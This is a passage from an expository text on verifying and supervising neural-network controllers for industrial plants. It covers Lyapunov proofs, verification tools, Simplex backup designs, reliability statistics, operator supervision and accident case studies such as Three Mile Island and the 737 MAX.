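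A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proof itself. Engineers in other fields allow for it by adding a safety margin, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software has any clear equivalent. The control example does have a margin, since the engineer assumed that a was 1 and the proof holds up to 2.5, but it covers only the errors that the engineer thought to include. If the actuator responded half a second late, even the exact rule u = −3x would produce growing swings, and the engineer could not discover this by varying a.

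### Barriers and reachable sets

Often the urgent requirement is that the plant never enters a dangerous state, whether or not it settles at the setpoint. Engineers can prove this by showing that a barrier function, which is positive at safe states and zero at the boundary of the dangerous ones, never reaches zero while the plant runs.

For a tank that overflows at 3 metres, the barrier function can be 3 − h, where h is the level in metres. Suppose engineers can show that the controller never lets the level rise faster than 3 − h metres per minute. At 2 metres the level may rise by up to 1 metre per minute, but at 2.9 metres by only 0.1. The rise slows as the level approaches the rim, so the level never reaches it. A controller that drained the tank completely would also pass this test. If running dry destroys the pump, the proof is still correct, but the specification is wrong because it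 sets no minimum level.

Another method is to calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at some later time. In the Lyapunov example, x′ always lies between −2.5x and −1.5x when x is positive, so a deviation that starts between 1 and 2 will be between 0.08 and 0.45 one second later. If none of the reachable sets up to a given time contains a dangerous state, the plant is safe until then. For complicated plants, engineers have to calculate sets that are somewhat too large. The excess tends to build up from step to step, so in a long calculation the sets may include dangerous states that the plant would never reach.

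### How to put bounds on a network

All of this depends on showing that the network stays in its band. Verification tools can do this by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every value of x in a range. Testing a million values isn't enough, because the network could leave the band between them.

Here is a toy network with two units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

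h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

u = −3.2h₁ + 2.8h₂

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. If x is between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so u is between −3.2 and 2.8. Since 3x is between −3 and 3, the departure from the simple rule, e = u + 3x, must be between −6.2 and 5.8. These bounds are correct but useless, because the true range is −0.2 to 0. They are so wide because the method treats x and the two units as varying independently.

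Splitting the range at zero and keeping the formulas works much better. When x is positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero, so u = −3.2x and e = −0.2x. When x is negative, u = −2.8x and e = 0.2x. In both cases |e| is 0.2|x|, well within 0.5|x|, so the stability proof applies to this network.

The best tools do much the same on a large scale. They bound each unit with linear formulas in the inputs, so that terms can cancel, and they split the problem wherever the bounds are still too loose. Splitting can produce too many pieces to check, since 300 units that can each be on or off have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Over a small range of inputs, though, many units can't switch between on and off, and the tools only have to split on the others.

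### What current tools can verify

Checking a network with 300 units was once a serious challenge. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks of that size that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Although each network has only five inputs, checking a property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

ACAS Xu is now a routine test in an annual contest for verification tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding inputs that violate the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138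 million parameters.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 problems on two image networks with about 70,000 parameters each, built from the transformer layers that language models use. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The test's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track.

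Verification tools have bugs, like other software. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Some of these were invalid counterexamples, which would waste an engineer's time, but a false proof could get someone hurt. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real controller rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a certificate, a proof that can be checked separately. Certificates would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, the runner-up, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main track.

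The contest's control problems are much smaller than its image problems. One set involves proving that, for a drone flown by a neural controller, a Lyapunov function decreases throughout ring-shaped regions around the target state. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to this approximation. The combined network has six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, but the tool in third place overall proved none of the 68 true properties. In another set, three tools solved all 12 problems about safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. These proofs establish that a plant starting in a safe region stays there, so they are closely related to barrier functions.

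Another set uses networks with up to 402 inputs to predict generator settings for power grids. The tools check whether the predictions could break limits on power flow, generation or voltage by more than a given tolerance. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems. The designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they test don't exactly match physical laws.

An image proof typically covers tiny changes to one picture, while a stability proof has to cover a whole region of states and include the plant's equations. This is probably the main reason why the image proof for a network with 138 million parameters is not grounds for optimism about fusion. The TCV controller was far smaller, but it received 91 magnetic and coil-current readings, and splitting the range of each in half would divide the input space into more than 10²⁷ pieces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation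 Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as still out of reach.

### Training a controller together with its proof

Engineers can train a controller to be easy to verify, rather than start with a finished one. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train two networks, one to control the plant and one to serve as V. They first train the controller to copy a standard linear controller, then train V to fall under that controller, and finally train both together on states where V would rise. They build some versions of V to be always positive away from the setpoint, so for these they only need to verify that V falls.

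The verifier divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper limit on how much V could rise in one step from anywhere in each box. If the limit is negative for every box, V falls throughout the region, but this doesn't show that the plant stays there. Suppose V = x² + 4y², and engineers have verified the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1. A plant could go from (0, 0.9), where V is 3.24, to (1.5, 0), where V is 2.25. V has fallen, but the plant has left the square and the proof no longer applies. The guarantee holds only for starting points where V is below 1, its lowest value on the edge of the square, because the plant can't leave the square from there without V rising. Engineers call this smaller area a certified region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge it by verifying one ring after another around the original square.

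Engineers exclude a small area around the setpoint, where V decreases too little for the solver to confirm reliably. In the one-variable example, the band 0.5|x| has zero width at x = 0, so a network that outputs 0.001 there violates the condition, even though the plant would settle only about 0.0005 from its setpoint, too small an error to matter to an operator. With this area excluded, engineers may be able to prove that the plant ends up close to the setpoint, but not that it converges to it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a method that also covers the states near the setpoint.

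Ledesma Martin and Pauli demonstrate their method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking problem. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a certified neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height in simulation and works over a larger region than the proof guarantees. These results show that the mathematics works on textbook systems, but a refinery unit has far more variables and no equally exact model.

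### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can limit what a network does even when they can't verify it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for aerospace engineering, credits to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says its original purpose was to let engineers safely test new controllers and update old ones while a critical system was running. A complex controller with no guarantee runs the plant. When the plant gets too close to danger, a monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can switch back once the plant is safe and stable.

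When should the monitor switch? Take the plant x′ = x + u again, and suppose the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction. When x is 1, full effort only just cancels the growth, and beyond 1 no controller can bring the plant back. The backup can therefore guarantee recovery only while x is between −1 and 1. Waiting until x is nearly 1 would be too late, because the monitor checks the plant only every T seconds, and in the meantime the network might push as hard as possible in the wrong direction. If it does, a positive deviation x grows to (x + 1)eᵀ − 1, which is still below 1 only if

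x < 2e⁻ᵀ − 1

If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, it has to switch at about 0.81. If it checks every half second, it has to switch at 0.21, which leaves the network only a small part of the range. With checks every 0.7 seconds, no switching point is safe.

The backup must therefore be able to rescue the plant from any state in which it might receive control, including the worst state the network could put it in before the switch. It must do so with the plant's actuators and sensors as they are at that time. If wear reduces the actuator's maximum from 1 to 0.8, the plant cannot be rescued once its state reaches 0.8, so a monitor that switches at 0.81 acts too late. A false reading like the one in Choi and colleagues' test can also defeat the arrangement, because a monitor using the same sensor would not detect the error.

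Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a mobile robot that follows a path. They note that the size of the backup's certified region limits how much freedom the complex controller gets. Their design therefore has several backup controllers, calculates a safe region for the current circumstances while the robot is running, and can switch between backups during recovery. The tests ran first on the robot's equations, then in a detailed simulator that included effects missing from those equations, and finally on a physical robot. They report that the design kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and that it protected the robot from a controller trained to imitate examples. This is evidence that the design works on hardware, but a small robot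 is an easy case because it can usually stop.

Engineers can also keep the controller and add a safety filter, which adjusts its commands. On the tank, a filter would pass the network's commands through unchanged until one would cause a rise faster than 3 − h, and would then reduce the flow just enough to stay within that limit. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters must solve an optimisation problem while the plant is running and can cause chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth.

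### When there is no safe fallback

Switching works well in plants that already had an adequate controller, such as Google's data centres with their conventional cooling control, or refineries with PI loops beneath the MPC. Other plants need continuous, skilled control to avoid damage, so turning the controller off is not safe. The X-29 could not fly without its control system. Rothstein and colleagues admit that at DIII-D, sending no command can be worse than sending a bad one.

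For a very tall plasma in TCV, the vertical instability grew at more than 1,400 per second. If we treat the plasma as a faster version of the one-variable plant above, a safe switching point exists only if the monitor reacts within about half a millisecond. That is feasible, since the network itself sent a command every tenth of a millisecond. Providing a backup controller is harder. Engineers have to prepare TCV's conventional control separately for each plasma shape, so it could serve as a backup for those shapes, but perhaps not for a new one that only the network can hold.

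A last resort can also be unavailable when it is needed, as in the DIII-D discharge where the beams were already at minimum power. If no backup can recover the plant, the monitor can at best trigger a less damaging failure. Engineers then need stronger evidence that the network itself is safe.

### Failure-free hours and safety integrity levels

The big advantage of a record of operation over a proof is that it comes from the real plant and not from a model. How long does the record need to be?

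If a controller fails at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in N hours is e^(−λN). This probability is 5% when λ is about 3/N, so after N hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N per hour. Yokogawa's distillation trial lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, engineers could conclude with the same confidence only that the controller fails less than about once every twelve days on average.

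Targets for dangerous failures are much lower. Many come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A level applies to a particular safety function, such as keeping a pressure below its limit, and a higher level means that the function must be more reliable. For functions that operate continuously, the 3/N rule gives the following:

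| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

A thousand identical machines could accumulate the 30 million operating hours needed for SIL 3 in three and a half years, but their hours could be combined only if they all ran the same software in similar conditions. No such fleet of distillation columns exists, let alone one of tokamaks. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

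These strict targets make sense for large fleets, where small risks add up. The target for civil aircraft is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a critical system which just meets it would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid such long tests and didn't find one. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

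Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether the rate of improvement could predict the final reliability. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the later faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in some large software systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

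Repairs are a particular problem for neural networks because engineers often correct a network by retraining it, which can change every weight. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad repair can make ordinary software worse by any amount, so only a new run without failures can restore confidence. A retrained network probably has to start its record of failure-free operation again.

They also put the argument in terms of belief. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. By their calculation, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

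t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run for a million is about one in a thousand. Someone who has tested it for only 1,000 hours can be confident of a million only if they were already confident before the test. A developer's good reputation justifies little of that confidence. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a similar calculation gives a one-in-twelve chance that it will fail next time. "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" argues that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough.

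Simulation makes some very long tests feasible. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 360 million decisions in 30 million hours. If a computer can simulate and check each decision in a tenth of a second, a hundred computers can finish the test in about four days. Butler and Finelli had already noted that this was possible in principle for slow systems. However, their calculation treats each input as an independent test, and successive readings from a cooling system depend on one another. The simulator may also be wrong. In a review two decades later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and say that the main doubts now concern the test equipment and how it determines whether an answer is correct.

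Littlewood and Strigini are also scathing about the usual alternative, in which developers follow recommended practices that become stricter with each safety integrity level (SIL). They call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what following those practices shows about a system's reliability. Other specialists had told them that putting probabilities on design faults is a waste of effort. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, because it depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

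Even a very long record covers only the conditions that occurred during it. If a type of grid disturbance happens once in 50 years on average, there is about a 90% chance that a five-year record doesn't include one. Also, if the operators switch to a different raw material, the earlier hours are evidence about a process the plant no longer runs. But a record is better than a proof at exposing a wrong specification, because a ruined pump counts as a failure even if no engineer thought to forbid it.

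### Dividing the burden

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design plants so that no complex program has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a learned controller pushes the plant towards danger at most once in 1,000 hours, and a separate protective system fails to stop it at most once in 10,000 such demands. Together they would allow at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the 3/N rule, engineers could support the first number with 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months, and the second with 30,000 successful tests of the protective system. This is much easier than running the plant for the 3,400 failure-free years needed to support the combined figure directly.

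Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the protective system is as reliable in the emergencies that the network causes as it was in the tests. Two identical copies of a program would fail this condition because both contain the same faults. Using different designs helps, but it does not guarantee that failures will be independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence at these levels by experiment, because that would take as long as testing the whole system.

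A Simplex backup is less likely than a second copy of the network to fail when the network does, because it is simpler and has an easier job. It could still fail in the same states, such as those where the actuators are at their limits. If the backup failed once in 100 of the emergencies that this network caused, instead of once in 10,000, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times too high for SIL 3. The 30,000 tests therefore have to resemble those emergencies, and engineers who can't explain the network will have to search for them by experiment.

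## People who supervise machines they cannot follow

In many plants, the last backup is a human operator. Designers can't measure an operator's reliability by putting them through 30,000 emergencies and counting the failures, so they usually assume that a trained operator will notice trouble and respond correctly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation itself makes this assumption less likely to be true.

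### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. They no longer do the routine work that kept them good at the difficult work.

An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setpoint with a few actions, while a beginner makes the reading swing around the target. Operators lose their timing and their feel for how far to turn a valve when they don't use them, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the job requires better than average skill. If the readings then start to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether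 the cause is the fault or their own clumsy control.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades. They learn how it behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. They also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, whereas an operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without it. She also reports a concern that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the time, and that later generations would not have their skills.

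Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

A good controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose scale builds up in the heated tank's exchanger, so that the PI controller has to open the steam valve two percentage points further each week. If the valve starts at 50%, the temperature stays at its setpoint for 25 weeks, until the valve is fully open, and then begins to fall. An operator who watches only the temperature gets no warning before it falls.

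Bainbridge's most important point for learned controllers is that companies install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and consider more variables, then ask a person to check its decisions, which nobody can do in real time. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgment wasn't good enough to run the process, it is hard to say why it should prevail when the person and the computer disagree. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and she was writing about computers that followed rules engineers had specified. She concludes that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A neural network can't meet that condition, so engineers would have to replace it with something simpler, as Rudin recommends.

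She also suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. For failures that develop within seconds, she accepts only a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the process.

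### Skill, reliance and distrust

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on the studies available at the time. Later experiments support much of it, with some corrections.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, with different levels of automation. The pilots were rusty, but their hand flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that Bainbridge was right to worry about knowledge, but perhaps worried too much about manual skill.

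A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a similar loss in medicine. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop.

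People also rely too much on automation that usually works. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers perform several simulated flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and roughly four-fifths when it varied. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while students whose aid failed to point out the same events responded correctly to only 59%.

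People also often distrust machines that are reliable. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, people distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. But the explanation also made people trust the aid more when it was unreliable.

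Most of these studies were short experiments with volunteers who had nothing at stake. Refinery operators make both mistakes with model predictive control (MPC). Some switch it off whenever it puzzles them, and others trust it completely.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania failed. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.

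Emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, made them fear that the system was filling up completely. No instrument showed the water level around the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff assumed that the core was covered as long as the pressurizer level was high enough.

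That works in normal operation, but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The water level there could therefore rise while the system as a whole was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and part of it melted.

The commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not overridden the automatic system running the injection pumps.

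The operators' misunderstanding was central to the accident, but others had already worked out what the operators were missing. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and operators there also interfered with the injection. The reactor was at only 9% power, and closing a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. An engineer at another utility also analysed the problem, and an official at the nuclear regulator warned that operators were likely to make this mistake, but none of these warnings reached the power companies.

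The control room did not help either. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. One sentence explaining that a rising level with falling pressure can mean a leak would have helped the operators more than most of this information.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The larger engines on the Boeing 737 MAX tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

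Most of the rule that the MCAS software followed can be stated in a few sentences, but FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware of prior flight* reports that the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS and that their training did not cover it. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully at the end, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157 people the following March.

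Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved without their command, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. But the company did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The same fault would also shake the control column, as a stall warning does, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the test pilots faced a much clearer situation than the accident crews. Boeing also assumed that crews would correctly handle a malfunction within three seconds and never tested repeated activation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

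Another crew had the same false reading on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut off the electric power to the stabiliser. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again, and the pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

The captain didn't need to know that MCAS existed. He intervened, in Woodward's sense, by switching the power off and on, and found which switch stopped the trouble. An override can therefore work even when the operator can't explain the machine. But the captain could see that the movement was wrong, he had time to experiment, and he had another way to fly the aircraft.

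The Ethiopian crew had less room to recover. By then, the US aviation regulator had ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false reading and tell pilots to leave the stabiliser's power off. The flight data suggest that the crew did turn it off, but this was not enough, because the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and holding the aircraft level without that power took continuous force on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed the stabiliser responding to electric commands, so the power was apparently on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

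### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power when the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in the early afternoon of 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts investigated from May 2025 to March 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, mostly to do with controlling voltage.

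Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. For example, a hypothetical plant that absorbs 20 units while generating 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 after halving its output, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant that disconnected would absorb nothing, which would raise the voltage further and could make other plants disconnect.

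In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* says they reduced exports and reconnected lines. This stopped the oscillations but also lightened the load on the lines, which raises voltage. Voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

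Voltages began rising quickly at 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16, and 928 more within about two seconds. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer disconnected, the ordinary power lines to France had disconnected too.

Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. People had to switch in the rest by hand, and there was no time. Spain also let its high-voltage grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, a level at which some generators could disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420. Automatic emergency systems worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for shortages of generation.

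A better understanding of the grid might have helped earlier in the day. Significant swings in voltage had begun by 10:30, and the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. pv magazine reports that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied. But even a perfect explanation would have been nearly useless during the last 24 seconds. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, which gives operators less to do in an emergency.

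The inquiry also shows how people can explain a system too complicated for anyone to follow as it runs. The panel simulated what-if scenarios and ruled out some tempting explanations. For example, more inertia from heavy spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The explanation took almost eleven months, and the reasons for some of the early disconnections are still unknown.

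Machine learning caused none of these three accidents, but they are evidence of what happens when people supervise complicated machines. In each case, investigators could eventually examine rules and equipment that engineers had designed. They may not be able to do the same with a neural network.

### Displays of mass, energy and purpose

Operators could do better with displays that show how a plant works. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed describing a plant at five levels, which he called an abstraction hierarchy. From lowest to highest, the levels cover the appearance and location of equipment, the condition of components such as valves and pumps, general processes such as heating, flows of mass and energy, and the plant's purpose. An operator can look up a level to see why something is done, or down a level to see how. In the heated tank, for example, the steam valve is open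 to heat the liquid, the heating replaces the energy that the outgoing liquid carries away, and this keeps the outlet temperature at its setpoint.

In 1992 Kim Vicente and Rasmussen built a method called ecological interface design on this idea. It puts the higher levels on the screen along with the valves and temperatures, so that operators can see when the plant breaks a relationship that should always hold. For a tank of liquid, one such relationship is

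change in stored mass = mass flowing in − mass flowing out

Suppose 10 kilograms flow into a tank every second, 8 flow out, and the level is steady. Each reading could be normal on its own, but the tank should be gaining 2 kilograms a second. Either it has a leak or an instrument is wrong. An operator can see the mismatch without having met this fault before. Mass balance holds whatever controller runs the tank, so this check would be just as useful if the controller were a neural network.

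Vicente and others tested the method on DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs. Some participants saw the components and the goals, while others also saw the mass and energy balances. In a 1996 experiment by William Pawlak and Vicente, the two groups performed about equally well in normal operation, but those who saw the balances detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

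Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente then had six people run the simulation regularly for six months. Average speed in normal operation was again similar, although people without the balances occasionally took much longer than usual, even after months of practice. The balances helped with faults, but they led to a deeper understanding of the plant only in people who actively thought about what the display showed. In 1983, Bainbridge had already wondered whether operators would learn much from a display so clear that they hardly had to think about it.

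Results from larger simulators are more mixed. In 2007, Greg Jamieson tested professional operators on a petrochemical process. Those whose ecological displays included information about specific tasks worked faster and took fewer control actions than those with the existing displays. In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested licensed nuclear crews and found that ecological displays improved their awareness of the plant mainly while they were watching for events that no procedure covered.

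The method also needs good sensors. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson reported in 2004 that an ecological display of a simulated pasteurising plant gave the best fault diagnosis when the plant had plenty of sensors and the worst when it had few. The accident at Three Mile Island suggests why. A mass balance that relied on the control room's signals would have shown water going in, none leaving through the relief valve, and a rising level in the pressurizer. Because these readings are consistent with each other, the display could have strengthened the operators' mistaken belief.

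Bainbridge also doubted that operators could choose between displays at several levels of abstraction when they were short of time. On the Spanish grid, a display of the reactive power balance would have been most useful in the morning, before the emergency began.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A display of balances shows the state of the plant. Most explainable AI instead gives reasons for the machine's decision, which is closer to what Dzindolet and colleagues tried in 2003. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model, and explanations likewise increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when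 the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

More trust isn't always bad. Suppose a controller proposes 95 good moves and 5 bad ones, and an explanation leads the operator to accept 80% of the good moves instead of 70%, and 60% of the bad moves instead of 50%. On average, the operator accepts 9.5 more good moves and 0.5 more bad ones. This could be worthwhile if bad moves do little harm. But the operator is no better at telling good moves from bad, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 percentage points.

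In maze-solving experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the explanations made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. The explanation of the greenhouse heater could help in this way, because an operator can check it against the forecast more easily than they could check a list of scores.

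None of the participants in these experiments was running a plant. An operator with ten alarms sounding will have less time to check sources than someone answering quiz questions, so the benefits may be smaller in a control room.

### What an override is worth

Suppose a controller sometimes makes moves that look strange, and a fraction p of them are mistakes. Let h be the probability that the operator overrides a mistaken move, and f the probability that the operator overrides a good one. Let B be the loss that a correct override prevents and C the loss that a needless one causes. The average value of the override for each strange move is

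p h B − (1 − p) f C

An operator who can't tell mistakes from good moves overrides both equally often, so h equals f and the value becomes

h [ p B − (1 − p) C ]

The sign of the bracket doesn't depend on the operator, so the operator's judgment adds nothing. If the bracket is negative, the plant would do best with nobody ever using the override. If it is positive, someone should use the override every time, and an automatic switch could do this faster.

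For example, suppose 5 of 100 strange moves are mistakes, each correct override prevents 10 units of loss, and each needless one adds 1. Overriding every time prevents 50 units and adds 95, for a net loss of 45. An operator with good enough judgment to override 80% of the mistakes and only 10% of the good moves prevents 40 units and adds 9.5, for a net gain of 30.5.

If each mistake would cause a loss of 100 units instead, overriding every time gains 405, while the same skilled operator gains only 390.5, because the one mistake in five that the operator misses causes a bigger loss than all the needless overrides. When failures cause very large losses and switching off causes small ones, even quite a good judge can do worse than an automatic rule.

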